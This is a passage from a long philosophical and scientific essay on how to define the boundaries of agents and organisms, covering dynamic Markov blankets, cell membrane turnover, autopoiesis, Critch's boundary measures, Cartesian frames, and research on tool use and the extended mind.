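| 1 | boundary | inside | boundary | outside | outside | outside |
| 2 | outside | boundary | inside | boundary | outside | outside |
| 3 | outside | outside | boundary | inside | boundary | outside |
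| 4 | outside | outside | outside | boundary | inside | boundary |

A location's label may change from one step to the next, but never directly between "inside" and "outside". Location 4 has to become "boundary" before it can catch fire, and it will become "boundary" again when it burns out. The rule only limits how each location's label changes over time, so an inside location can sit next to an outside one, and the inside needn't be in one piece.

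The model also contains three sets of hidden variables: s for the outside, b for the boundary and z for the inside. They summarize what all the locations with a given label are doing, much as temperature and pressure summarize a gas. At each step, a linear rule with added noise produces their next values from their current ones. Some coefficients of this rule must be zero:

| | Current s | Current b | Current z |
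| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next s | free | free | 0 |
| Next b | free | free | free |
| Next z | 0 | free | free |

Because of the two zeros, the inside and the outside can affect each other only through the boundary. But the middle row lets the same boundary variable respond to both sides, which is how the membrane that recorded a match created a dependence. Beck and Ramstead write that independence given the boundary's path follows from the absence of direct interaction between inside and outside. That is true if the boundary divides into sensory and active parts, a case they discuss, but the table doesn't require this division. So a fitted model can have the connections of a blanket without the independence that defines one.

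The label at each location determines which variable the measurements there depend on. At a location labelled "inside", the readings are a linear function of z plus noise, and readings at the other two labels depend in the same way on b and s. Burned and unburned fuse are both outside the flame but give quite different readings, so each label has several "roles", each with its own linear function.

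To fit the model, the algorithm uses its current estimate of the hidden variables to calculate how probable each label is at each location and time, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the hidden variables. After repeating these two steps some number of times, it also updates the coefficients, the noise levels and the probabilities of label changes, then repeats the whole process. Every estimate draws on the whole recording, so later events can affect the label a location gets at an earlier time.

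The process can settle on different answers depending on where it starts, so Beck and Ramstead run it at least ten times, with 50 passes through the data each time, and keep the run with the best score. The score is a lower bound on the log-probability of the measurements under the model. Because the calculation averages over the possible values of the coefficients, a more flexible model spreads its probability over many recordings that never occurred, and scores worse unless it fits the data enough better to make up for this. This automatic Occam's razor selects one blanket from the enormous number available.

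### The simulated fuse

The fuse is a line of fuel grains with slightly random spacing, one unit apart on average. A grain ignites when it reaches a critical temperature of 0.4 or 0.5, in the simulation's own units. Oxidizer diffuses in from the side and determines how fast the burning grains release heat. Beck and Ramstead vary the fuel along the fuse and the oxidizer over time, so the flames travel at different average speeds. Some flames speed up and slow down regularly, some do so randomly, and some go out.

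The training data consist of 200 flames, each recorded at 200 locations and 800 points in time. The algorithm receives only the temperature and the concentrations of fuel and oxidizer at each location. It has four dimensions for each set of hidden variables and 12 roles in total.

In the best-scoring run, the labels follow the flame along the fuse. The inside is the burning zone and uses one role. The boundary has a front part and a back part, and uses two roles. Overall, the algorithm typically uses about seven of the 12 roles, and the fitted dynamics have roughly six of a possible 12 dimensions, so the preference for simple descriptions has had an effect. Each flame gets its own labels, so the labels can differ depending on what the flame meets on the way, as Eisenstat's argument requires.

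One of the flames dies out around time 120 and disappears from the labels too. A blanket with fixed members would have kept surrounding the same stretch of fuse after it went cold.

In some runs, the object was instead the burned stretch behind the flame, and the zone releasing heat was its boundary. Beck and Ramstead call this solution less sensible, but it isn't absurd. The burned stretch grows, and fuse joins it only by passing through the burning zone, so the solution respects the ban on direct changes. These runs scored lower, which is some evidence for the method, because the score doesn't depend on what people would call a flame. However, Beck and Ramstead decided beforehand that there was one object, and they judge the result by how well it matches intuition, without a numerical measure of agreement.

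The hidden variables were less intuitive than the labels. The inside variable followed the heat released, with its sign reversed, and had little to do with the flame's position, which the environment's variable tracked instead. The free energy principle describes the inside of a thing as inferring the state of the outside. Here it would be at least as natural to say that the fuse infers the flame. Beck and Ramstead hadn't expected this, but they don't count it as a failure, because their equations treat the two sides symmetrically and they see no reason why a model should always centre on the agent.

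### A cradle, an attractor and a cell

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls. When you lift the ball at one end and let go, it strikes the row and stops, and the ball at the far end swings out. Beck and Ramstead simulated it with zero to three balls lifted at the start, and compared their method with an earlier one that derives a single fixed blanket from the forces between the balls. The earlier method always found one object centred on the middle ball, no matter how many balls were moving.

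The dynamic method most often made the moving balls the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls the environment. A ball became part of the boundary only during an impact, so most of the time the boundary contained no balls, although its hidden variables remained in the model. In the next most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other. Both solutions correspond to ways that people see the toy, as one pendulum or as two groups of balls that interact. But they put the boundary in quite different places, so parsimony hasn't produced a single obvious boundary even for five balls.

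Beck and Ramstead also tested the algorithm on the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which one point circles in one region for a while, then crosses over and circles in another. The algorithm had only this point to label, and labelled it "object" in the left region, "environment" in the right one and "boundary" on the way across. They suggest that this could be a phase transition in which one object changes identity. That is a useful description of the data, but the point has no surroundings here. The labels can evidently mark either a change in behaviour or an edge between two things, and the model's output doesn't show which.

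The last experiment is closer to biology. It uses Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract or repel one another depending on their distance. Beck and Ramstead chose a version in which a random mix of particles forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Later the membrane grows rotating structures that resemble flagella, and the nucleus tightens.

The algorithm could use up to 11 objects, and it used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The labels of eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing from nucleus to organelle to membrane and back. This is a small case of turnover, since the parts persist while particles move in and out of them.

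But the method labelled the membrane as a different object when it changed form, and did the same with the nucleus. A biologist following one cell through its development would probably say that the same membrane had grown flagella. The method groups things by how they behave, and for Beck and Ramstead the statistics of a boundary define a type of object, so two things of the same type needn't be the same individual. None of the five labels picks out the whole cell, either. This isn't a failure of the experiment, since Beck and Ramstead set out to find the cell's parts, but it leaves out the boundary that would matter most for an account of organisms.

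### Labels in hindsight

Beck and Ramstead say that their algorithm divides systems sensibly but that nobody should rely on it for prediction. One reason is that the model uses a linear rule, and fire isn't linear. The model treats whatever the rule can't capture as noise, so its forecasts blur too quickly.

A separate problem is that the model's labels change without regard to where the flame is. In the general theory, the chance that a label changes depends on the state of the boundary, so fuse next to a hot front is likely to catch fire. Beck and Ramstead removed this link to make the calculation manageable. Suppose that every permitted change of label has a one-in-ten chance at each step. After 20 steps without new measurements, a location that started outside has a 39% chance of being outside, 33% of being boundary and 27% of being inside, whether the flame was one grain away or at the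 far end of the fuse. The algorithm can find a flame in a recording, but it hasn't learned how flames move. Beck and Ramstead plan to address both problems with models that switch between several linear rules.

A better model of motion still wouldn't settle what makes one blanket the right one. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that the free energy principle doesn't settle this and that they had to bring in parsimony from outside. They also say that a good label has no special metaphysical status and is justified by making observations less surprising to whoever uses it. In Bruineberg and colleagues' terms, that makes the flame's edge a Pearl blanket. That justification also makes it hard to tell how much the blanket contributes. A model with the same labels and the same preference for simplicity, but without the two zeros, might find the flame just as well, and Beck and Ramstead don't report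 that comparison.

Cartesian frames avoid the problem of turnover because they don't list an agent's matter, but they have trouble with the flame for another reason. If fuel, oxidizer and temperature determine everything the flame does, its matrix has a single row, and it controls nothing. A modeller could treat random fluctuations inside the flame as its options, but then any noisy object would have options too. A blanket gives the flame a boundary but doesn't settle whether it is an agent, and Beck sees no sharp line between agents and objects. In an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he said that for a purist about the free energy principle, the two have the same structure and differ only in degree. On this view, an agent is a very sophisticated object whose internal states represent things over very long time scales. The simulated flame's internal states represented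 how much heat it was giving off.

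## A cell that rebuilds its own membrane

Friston usually contrasts the candle flame with the cell membrane, which he thinks lasts long enough to be a Markov blanket. In *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, the philosopher Kathryn Nave rejects this contrast and argues that cells are much more like candle flames than pendulums. She points out that cells constantly take in pieces of their membrane and add new ones, and also replace the enzymes inside them, so a blanket of particular molecules would fall apart long before the organism did.

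The objection is that the parts of the boundary change while the organism persists, and that the boundary exists only because the organism keeps rebuilding it. A definition could account for the replacement of parts and still leave out the rebuilding.

### How long the parts last

Nave's main example is *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould whose single cells crawl around like amoebae. She says the membrane turns over completely in 4–10 minutes. The figure comes from Aguado-Velasco and Bretscher (1999), in *Circulation of the Plasma Membrane in Dictyostelium*, who used a fluorescent dye to measure how fast the cells take in their own surface. A cell took in an area equal to its whole surface about every 4–10 minutes.

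Those cells were feeding, so they swallowed a lot of membrane along with their food, and they were floating in liquid, where they couldn't crawl. In *Turnover and flow of the cell membrane for cell migration*, Tanaka, Kikuchi and colleagues (2017) therefore studied crawling cells at a later stage of life, when they take in much less membrane. They stained the membrane with a fluorescent lipid and watched the stain move inside. On average, half of it had left the surface after 324 seconds. At a steady rate, this means a cell takes in an area of membrane equal to its whole surface every 7.8 minutes, which is within the older range. In cells that were about to gather into a colony and crawled faster, half of the stain left the surface in only 106 seconds.

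The faster a cell crawled, the faster it took in membrane. Tanaka and colleagues also used a laser to bleach marks into the upper and lower surfaces, and the marks on both surfaces drifted towards the rear. This fits a fountain-like flow, in which the cell adds membrane at the front and removes it at the back. So replacing the boundary seems to be part of how the cell moves.

In some kinds of cell, though, membrane that has been taken in returns to the surface, so a lipid may leave the boundary and rejoin it many times. An earlier measurement on *Dictyostelium*, which tracked surface proteins instead of lipids, gave 45 minutes for a complete exchange. If no lipids returned, only about one in 2,200 of the original ones would still be at the surface after an hour. Recycling makes the turnover less dramatic than it sounds, but a blanket with fixed members still doesn't match the boundary, because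 a lipid inside the cell isn't part of the boundary while it is there.

Nave also says that a cell's enzymes last for far less time than the cell does. That depends on the enzyme and the tissue. *Polyamine biosynthesis in Xenopus laevis* says the enzyme ornithine decarboxylase has a half-life of less than an hour in most mammalian tissues, but most proteins last longer. Hasper, Welle and colleagues (2023), in *Turnover and replication analysis by isotope labeling*, fed mice a heavy form of nitrogen for up to 32 days and tracked how quickly it replaced the ordinary form in thousands of proteins. The median protein half-life was 1.7 days in the large intestine, 2.4 in the liver, 5.7 in the heart and 6.1 in fat. Proteins turned over faster than cells in tissues where cells divide slowly, but at a similar rate to cells where they divide quickly.

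For the enzymes, Nave cites Toyama and Hetzer (2013), *Protein homeostasis*, although its abstract emphasizes the growing number of proteins known to last a cell's whole lifetime. A blanket would need enough of these proteins at the cell's edge, but they tend to be elsewhere. In the liver and intestine, for example, Hasper and colleagues found that the longest-lived proteins included many that package DNA in the nucleus.

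### New molecules in the same places

Keith Duggar, a co-host of Machine Learning Street Talk who studied biology, replies in *The Physics of Survival* that when he thought of a membrane as a Markov boundary, he never meant a permanent set of molecules.

Nave anticipates the reply that the parts of a blanket could be what she calls formal parts, positions in the cell's organization that different molecules fill at different times. This is quite realistic for the slime mould. Tanaka and colleagues followed 20 crawling cells and found that each cell's surface area changed by at most about 5%, even as its shape changed a great deal. You could number the places in such a membrane and let the state of each place be whatever is there at the time. Beck and Ramstead's changing labels, which tracked a flame along a fuse, achieve something similar without numbering the places.

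So turnover doesn't rule out blankets. Nave replies that someone still has to identify the organization amid the changing matter, and that after that it isn't clear what the blanket adds. She accepts that a modeller may ignore turnover for a narrow purpose, such as explaining how an animal regulates its temperature. But she thinks a general theory of life can't ignore it, because metabolism is what distinguishes organisms from machines.

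### A boundary that needs upkeep

Nave illustrates what she thinks blankets leave out with two pendulums that hang from the same beam and influence each other through it. When the pendulums stop, the beam is still there and will connect them again if someone pushes one. The beam shapes their motion but isn't produced by it, whereas an organism's membrane and enzymes shape the chemistry that rebuilds them. Nave cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1953 that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism has to keep going to exist.

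In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave argues against a tradition that explains purposive behaviour in both animals and guided missiles by feedback control, according to New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*. Feedback control keeps a system stable when something outside disturbs it. Nave argues that organisms are unstable even when nothing disturbs them, and must continually produce themselves.

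One of the slime-mould experiments complicates the comparison with a flame. When Tanaka and colleagues cut off the cells' energy supply with sodium azide, a poison, the stain stayed where it was. The cells had stopped taking in membrane, but the membrane was still there. A flame goes out almost as soon as it runs out of fuel, whereas a membrane can outlast the activity that renews it, at least for the length of a recording. A poisoned cell does eventually break down, so Nave is right that the boundary depends on the activity. But most of the rapid turnover isn't upkeep, because it is something the cell does to its membrane rather than decay the cell has to repair.

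### Autopoiesis and closure of constraints

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of upkeep in the early 1970s and named it autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components it needs, including the boundary that holds it together. The organizational closure that Beer found in the glider belongs to the same tradition.

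In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer simulation of a minimal case. It takes place on a grid with three kinds of element: substrate, a catalyst and links. Three things can happen:

- Near the catalyst, two pieces of substrate combine into a link.
- Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
- Any link can decay back into two pieces of substrate.

Substrate can pass through a chain, but links and the catalyst can't. Once a ring has closed around the catalyst, substrate keeps coming in and the ring traps new links, which build up inside. When a link in the ring decays, one of these free links can drift into the gap and repair it.

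(The published rules don't quite produce this. In the 1990s, Barry McMullin tried to rebuild the simulation and found that the free links joined up with one another inside the ring, which left too few for repairs. The original program turned out to contain a rule, missing from the paper, that stopped free links from bonding close to an existing chain.)

In 2015, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio gave a more general account in terms of constraints. A constraint changes how a process runs but stays the same while the process runs. Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen, and an enzyme constrains a reaction. One constraint can depend on another. For example, a membrane depends on an enzyme if the membrane needs new lipids to last and the enzyme constrains the reaction that makes them. A set of constraints is closed if every member depends on at least one other member and has at least one other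 member depending on it.

A cell's enzymes and membrane form a closed set because the membrane also keeps in the machinery that replaces worn-out enzymes. An engine's cylinder and piston don't form one, because they direct the expanding gas but the gas doesn't build them. The 1974 simulation meets only half of this standard, because its ring depends on the catalyst, but the catalyst never wears out and so doesn't depend on the ring.

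The definition also explains how a membrane can be both a stable boundary and a product of the cell. Over a second or so, the membrane hardly changes and constrains whatever crosses it. Over ten minutes, the cell has to renew it. Friston's requirement that a blanket change slowly compared with the states around it fits the shorter time scale, and Nave's objection fits the longer one.

However, we can't use closure to locate an organism's edge. A spider makes its web, and the web catches food for the spider, so the web seems to belong to the closed set even though few people would call it part of the animal.

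### A changing blanket on its own

Suppose two rings of 16 links each have a catalyst inside. In one, every link has a 1% chance of decaying at each step, and free links fill every gap immediately. In the other, links never decay and the catalyst does nothing. If you record only which places hold a link, the two recordings are identical. A blanket that can change its members therefore fits both rings equally well.

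If someone removes the catalyst and the spare links, the ring that needs repairs has a 20% chance of being whole after ten steps and a 4% chance after twenty, while the other ring lasts forever.

A joint distribution could include this difference if it covered histories in which the catalyst fails. The presence of the catalyst would then predict whether there is a ring ten steps later. But that is a correlation between the inside and the existence of the boundary. The blanket condition, I(inside; outside | boundary) = 0, concerns only what passes between the two sides of a boundary, so it does not explain why the boundary is there.

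Letting a blanket's membership change therefore accounts for turnover but not upkeep. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz would add the processes that produce the membrane to the model. That seems right, but then those processes, rather than the blanket, would distinguish a cell from a permanent ring. Beck and Ramstead's simulated cell doesn't test this, because its particles never decay.

### Critch's definition of a living system

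Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, includes upkeep in the definition itself. He defines a living system by four properties:

- It is part of the world.
- It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which he calls the viscera, from the environment.
- The boundary divides into an active part, which carries influence outwards, and a passive part, which carries it inwards.
- The boundary and viscera together make decisions that perpetuate all four properties, including this one.

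To make this precise, Critch treats the world as a sequence of complete physical states, each of which depends on the past only through the state just before it. The state of the world at time t determines four variables: the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. In the ideal case, influence from one step to the next runs as follows:

| | From V | From A | From P | From E |
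| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To the next V and A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| To the next P and E | no | yes | yes | yes |

This is stricter than Beck and Ramstead's model, where a boundary variable could respond directly to both sides. Here the viscera directly affect only the active part of the boundary, and the environment only the passive part. Real systems will break these rules a little, so Critch measures by how much:

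Infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Agg stands for some way of combining the values at different times, such as an average or a maximum. Infiltration is how much the environment helps you predict the next state of the viscera and active boundary if you already know the current state of the whole system. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. Correlations left over from an earlier state of the membrane don't count as infiltration, because the current state of the viscera is already known.

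A hole might open in a membrane on one step in ten, with the boundary's state showing whether there is a hole. Whenever there is one, a fresh random bit from outside overwrites a bit inside. Infiltration is then 1 bit on a tenth of the steps and zero on the rest, which averages 0.1 bits. The choice of Agg can matter a great deal. If a cell lets in nothing for 99 steps and a full bit on the hundredth, its average infiltration is 0.01 bits, but its maximum is 1 bit.

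The measures also depend on which histories the distribution covers. If the environment never varies, infiltration is zero wherever you draw the boundary, because a constant can't carry information. A good test of a cell's boundary therefore has to include the kinds of disturbance the cell might meet.

### Decisions that keep the boundary going

Critch describes the system's behaviour with a decision rule, which takes the current V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule might update the system's beliefs in response to P, store them in V and choose an action in A. Critch judges the rule by how well it predicts what the system does, so it doesn't have to be a good one for the system.

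One of the error measures Critch suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the number of extra bits it costs to predict with the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. This error has two components:

average error = infiltration at that step + mismatch between the rule and the best possible rule

The rule doesn't take the environment as an input, so even the best rule's error can't be smaller than the infiltration, which is 0.1 bits in the leaky cell. If a rule's error stays small throughout some period, the boundary must have stayed mostly intact. The system's choices also can't have destroyed the conditions under which the rule applies, since a cell whose actions made it burst would soon stop behaving as the rule predicts. In this sense, the decisions perpetuate the boundary. Critch also defines a situation rule, which takes A, P and E and predicts the next P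 and E. If this rule stays accurate too, the environment is hospitable enough for the system to have a niche.

But small error doesn't show that the system's activity preserves the boundary. A sealed iron ball and a ring whose links never decay both follow the rule "stay as you are" extremely well. Critch's verbal definition requires a system to perpetuate itself, but his mathematical test measures whether a description stays accurate. The definition doesn't include a test for self-perpetuation, but you could add one by replacing the system's rule with "do nothing" and checking whether infiltration rises. It would rise for the ring that needs repairs and stay the same for the iron ball. It would also rise for a poisoned slime mould, but perhaps not for some time.

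Garrabrant liked the post but had doubts about dividing the boundary into active and passive parts. He thought some features would seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. For example, an ion channel that responds to one chemical outside the cell and another inside would seem to be controlled by both. Critch replied that you could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to determine whether the viscera or the environment controls each feature more. Garrabrant accepted that this gives a division but wasn't convinced that the resulting categories would be natural.

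### State spaces fixed in advance

V, A, P and E are functions of the whole state of the world and needn't correspond to particular regions or atoms, so Critch's definition can handle both movement and turnover. The viscera can be "whatever is inside the membrane", wherever the membrane is and whichever molecules it contains, provided someone supplies the functions.

The sets of possible values stay fixed, though. Critch requires the four variables to account for everything in the world without counting anything twice, and every combination of their values has to be a possible state of the world. This excludes an inside that grows. Suppose a world has three places in a row, each holding one bit, and a cell occupies either the first place or the first two. The world has 16 possible states, because the cell has two possible sizes and there are eight ways to fill the three places. The inside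 has six possible states, two when the cell is small and four when it is large. But 16 isn't a multiple of 6, so no other variables can combine freely with the inside to give exactly those 16 states.

You could avoid this by giving the small cell a dummy second place, but then that place would count as part of the cell before the cell had reached it. The crawling slime moulds cause less trouble because their volume and surface area hardly change, but a cell that doubles in size before it divides doesn't fit.

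The functions also give values when there is no cell, so there is a "state of the viscera" a century before the cell forms and a century after it dissolves. One reader of the post asked how the theory would handle a baby, which gradually acquires boundaries, and a person who loses agency over years of dying. Critch's measures handle dying reasonably well. Infiltration rises, the decision rule predicts less and less, and the boundary need not end at an exact moment. Birth is harder because someone has to specify which features of the world are the baby before there is anything for the boundary to enclose.

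### Frames for an agent that may not exist

A Cartesian frame can include worlds in which the agent never exists, such as the one where Garrabrant's meteor strikes before the umbrella carrier is born. Adding that world took away all of the agent's control, even over whether it carried an umbrella. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant notes that you could avoid this odd result by counting everything the agent can ensure as its output, instead of only what it controls. "Umbrella unless meteor" would then qualify. He prefers to focus on control because doing so has other useful properties, and to assume that no meteor strikes when necessary.

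If the meteor strikes after the agent has decided about the umbrella, the meteor column contains two worlds, one with an umbrella and one without, so carrying an umbrella is controllable again. An early death therefore removes all control, while a later one removes control only over what would have come afterwards.

In these examples, the agent's choices have no effect on whether it exists. For a cell that has to repair its own membrane, the matrix might look like this:

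| | Mild weather | Heat wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the membrane | alive | killed by heat |
| Don't repair it | dissolved | killed by heat |

Survival is preventable, because the cell can neglect its membrane, but it isn't ensurable, because a heat wave kills the cell whatever it does. The frame therefore captures the fact that the boundary lasts only if the cell acts to maintain it, which the blanket condition left out. This fact is in the frame because the modeller put the consequences of neglect into the matrix. The frame itself doesn't distinguish survival from any other property of the world.

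Assuming that there is no heat wave works as it did for the meteor. You delete the second column, and survival becomes controllable. You can't assume the cell's survival in the same way, because in mild weather the cell survives in one row and dissolves in the other. Keeping the mild-weather column leaves death possible, and deleting it removes the only world in which the cell lives. You could instead delete the row in which the cell fails to repair its membrane. That guarantees survival in mild weather, but the cell then has only one option and so controls nothing.

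## A person or monkey using a hand tool

Someone who picks up a cane gains new channels, because the cane's tip touches things the hand can't reach. Their molecules stay the same, whereas the molecules in a slime mould's membrane change while the membrane persists. William James wrote in 1890 that a surgeon seems to feel the end of the knife, and a duellist the tip of the rapier. If he was right, one could say that the user's boundary has moved to the tool's tip.

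Neuroscientists have tested whether the brain treats a tool as part of the body, while philosophers have argued about whether a Markov blanket puts the boundary of the mind inside the skin. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other.

### Macaques with a rake

Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996), in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, trained macaques to pull in distant objects with a rake. They recorded from a part of the brain where signals from touch and vision converge, and found many neurons that responded to both and seemed to represent the hand. Each of these neurons has a visual receptive field, the region of space where a visible object makes it respond. While the monkeys used the rake, the receptive fields changed to include either the whole length of the rake or all the space the monkeys could now reach.

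A field that follows the rake suggests that the brain treats the rake as part of the hand, but a field that covers everything within reach might only mark where the monkey can act.

The fields shrank back when the monkey returned to picking up food by hand, according to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*.

### A grabber and a longer arm

The brain controls movement using a model of the body's dimensions and position, which neuroscientists call the body schema. *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues, 2009) tested whether using a tool changes this model. Infrared markers tracked how participants reached for a block with their bare hand before and after using a 40 cm mechanical grabber to pick it up. The block was always 35 cm from the starting position, close enough to reach without the tool.

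In the first experiment, 14 people reached more slowly after using the grabber. Their hands accelerated less and took longer to reach top speed, but their grip on the block didn't change. Pointing slowed down too, although nobody had practised pointing with the tool. A repeat with 18 people gave nearly the same results. Another 17 trained with a wrist weight as heavy as the grabber, and their movements didn't change, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

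In the last experiment, 12 blindfolded people used their left index finger to show where the experimenter had touched their right arm. After using the grabber, they pointed to spots further apart for touches on the elbow and the middle fingertip, as if the arm had grown.

The neuroscientist Michael Arbib questioned this interpretation in The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*. He suggested that people move more slowly after putting down a tool because they are less confident. He also thought the blindfolded participants might have been pointing into a modified space, with no change in how they represented the arm. Cardinali replied that the movement was simple and that participants had done it well from the start. The wrist weight doesn't help settle the disagreement, because people wearing one still grasp things in the usual way and so have nothing to switch back from.

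### Feeling along a rod

According to Scientific American's *The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body*, the experiments on rods began after the neuroscientist Luke Miller, playing with a curtain rod in an apartment, noticed that he could tell without looking where along its length it had hit something. He and his colleagues then ran six experiments, including four with 10 participants each and one with 20. People were highly accurate at locating contacts on a hand-held wooden rod.

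*Supplementary Data to Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body* (Miller, Montroni and colleagues, 2018) describes finding where something hits a hand-held rod as an inverse problem. The rod has no touch receptors, but it vibrates differently depending on where it is hit, and the user works back from the vibrations in the hand to the point of contact. When Miller and colleagues simulated the hand's receptors, the timing of the simulated nerve signals closely predicted where participants thought the contact was. In the sixth experiment, half of the rod was foam. Participants held only wood, so the vibrations from the foam half were unexpected and gave them no useful information.

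*Extending Tactile Space With Handheld Tools* (Miller and Farnè, 2024) re-analyses eight experiments of this kind and concludes that users can locate touches on a held tool almost perfectly. The brain also seems to handle these touches much as it handles touches on the skin. *Somatosensory Cortex Efficiently Processes Touch Located Beyond the Body* (Miller, Fabio and colleagues, 2019) reports scalp recordings of electrical activity that showed similar stages of processing for touches on a rod and on the arm.

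A rod points the same way as the arm, which might make touches on it easier to locate. In *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, Longo, Forde and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 20 people a square wooden board to hold and tapped it in 36 places. Participants clicked on a picture of the board to show where they had felt each tap. On a scale where 0 means the answers were unrelated to the taps and 1 is the ideal, they scored 0.84 across the width of the hand and 0.43 along its length. Touch on the hand itself is also more precise across its width than along its length.

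The pattern was the same when 18 people turned their forearm by 90 degrees, so it follows the hand rather than the room. Longo and colleagues conclude that the brain reuses its methods for locating touch on skin for the board. But the board turned with the hand, so the pattern could also come from how a board vibrates in that grip. The researchers acknowledge that the grip may have affected the two directions differently. Holding the object seems to matter, because people are extremely poor at locating taps on a table when their hand only rests on it.

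### Attention to the tip

A monkey using a rake has good reason to watch the tip, because that's where the food is. Its neurons might respond to objects near the tip because the monkey is attending to them, even if its brain represents the hand as it did before. The same could be true of people.

Much of the research on people uses the crossmodal congruency task, in which participants report where on the hand they feel a vibration while ignoring a light. A light that conflicts with the vibration slows them down, especially when it is near the hand. If a tool extends the space that the brain treats as near the hand, lights all along the tool should interfere more. If the tool only shifts attention, interference should increase most where the user is attending, usually at the tip.

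*Does tool use extend peripersonal space?* (Holmes, 2012) re-analysed seven experiments that used this task. The results broadly confirmed that tools don't literally extend the space around the hand. However, the effects were small and the experiments had little statistical power, and Holmes questioned whether the task can test the idea at all.

*Against cortical reorganisation* also questions the usual reading of Iriki's neurons and proposes comparing tools with hands directly, using brain scans of 32 people with a missing hand who use a prosthesis. If long use made a prosthesis part of the body, their brains should represent it more like a hand than other people's brains do. The paper concludes that tool use doesn't go with increased embodiment. But the scans cover a region that represents what hands and tools look like, so the body schema that guides reaching could still have changed.

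The most recent test of the body schema is hard to interpret. In *Practice-dependent changes in body representation but not in reaching distance* (Jahanian Najafabadi and Kayser, 2026), 32 people used a virtual grabber in blocks of 30, 60, 90 or 120 trials. Before and after each block, they judged the distance between two points pressed against their forearm. The judged distance changed reliably only after the 120-trial block, when it fell by an average of 5.7 mm. But everyone used the tool, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of repeating the test alone. A direct comparison of the four block lengths also found no reliable difference, although it had limited statistical power.

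The direction of the change also complicates the evidence. Jahanian Najafabadi and Kayser take shorter distances to mean that the arm feels shorter, and they count this as a sign that the brain has incorporated the tool. Cardinali and colleagues drew the same conclusion from an arm that seemed longer. Both could be right, since the tests differ, but neither result is a strong test of the hypothesis, because the hypothesis fits a change in either direction.

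Attention is a weaker explanation of the rod experiments, because attending to a rod doesn't tell you where something hit it. To locate the hit, the brain has to interpret the rod's vibrations, which it could do without representing a longer arm. The evidence that the brain can interpret vibrations is much stronger than the evidence that the body schema grows.

### Hohwy and Clark on the edge of the mind

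The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argued in 2016 and 2017 that the mind ends inside the body. He starts from the free energy principle, according to which an organism persists by keeping its errors in predicting its sensory input low over the long run. Hohwy identifies the agent with whatever does this, and places it inside a Markov blanket of sensory and active states. In people, he puts the sensory states at the receptors, including those that monitor the joints and internal organs, and the active states mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions about movement. Since the blanket screens off everything further out, he concludes that the mind lies within it, which puts both the hand and a cane outside the mind.

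In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark defends the extended mind, the view that objects such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind. He accepts that agents have blankets but argues that each agent has more than one and that they can shift. Cells and organs have their own blankets, nested inside larger ones. In his view, none of these is privileged in itself, and which one matters depends on what you want to explain.

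His main example of change over time is metamorphosis. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, and the butterfly it becomes flies and drinks nectar. No single blanket lasts from one form to the other, but the organism persists. Clark therefore identifies the agent with the whole life cycle, a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundary. He thinks people do something similar as they learn to use new tools.

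Clark answers Hohwy's three objections to extended minds. One is that a notebook doesn't seem to help reduce prediction error. Clark replies that a part can help a system persist without predicting anything, like the grit that some birds swallow to grind their food.

Another objection was that any extended mind needs a definite boundary, and that over the long run this boundary is most likely the ordinary organism's. For example, someone who shoots a tiger reduces prediction error with a gun, but only briefly. Clark answers that a spider's web belongs to the system that keeps the spider alive, and that learning to use tools is a normal part of human development, much as metamorphosis is for a butterfly.

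Hohwy also objected that a notebook would be both inside the mind and among the things the mind represents, which would give one organism two overlapping agents. Clark compares the notebook to a blind person's cane. While the person is using the cane, it marks the limit of the evidence available to them. If they lose it, it becomes another object in the world. Clark sees this as one agent whose boundary has changed.

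Metamorphosis shows that an agent can have different blankets at different times. But the caterpillar's surface is gone by the time the butterfly emerges, whereas your skin is still there when you hold a cane. Clark allows for this by saying that an old blanket can survive nested inside a new one. The cane case depends on that claim, and the butterfly does little to support it.

Clark's reply also creates a problem for his own side. He discusses an experiment in which Botox injections stiffened people's faces and slowed their reading of emotional sentences. You could ask whether the facial movements are part of understanding the sentence or only an input to it. Clark writes that asking whether the face lies inside the blanket "goes no way at all towards providing an answer". If he is right, blankets can't show either that the mind stops at the receptors or that it includes a notebook.

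### Blankets around almost anything

A worse problem than nesting is that, in a causal graph without loops, Pearl's recipe gives a blanket for any set of variables, even those describing your left hand and a lamppost across the street. So having a blanket is no evidence that a person and a cane make up one agent, or that the nervous system is one.

Hohwy has an answer, because he counts only blankets that surround something that keeps prediction error low over the long run. That condition excludes the hand and the lamppost, but it doesn't obviously exclude a cane someone has used every day for forty years. Either way, the long-run condition is then what selects the boundary.

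### A cane with two edges

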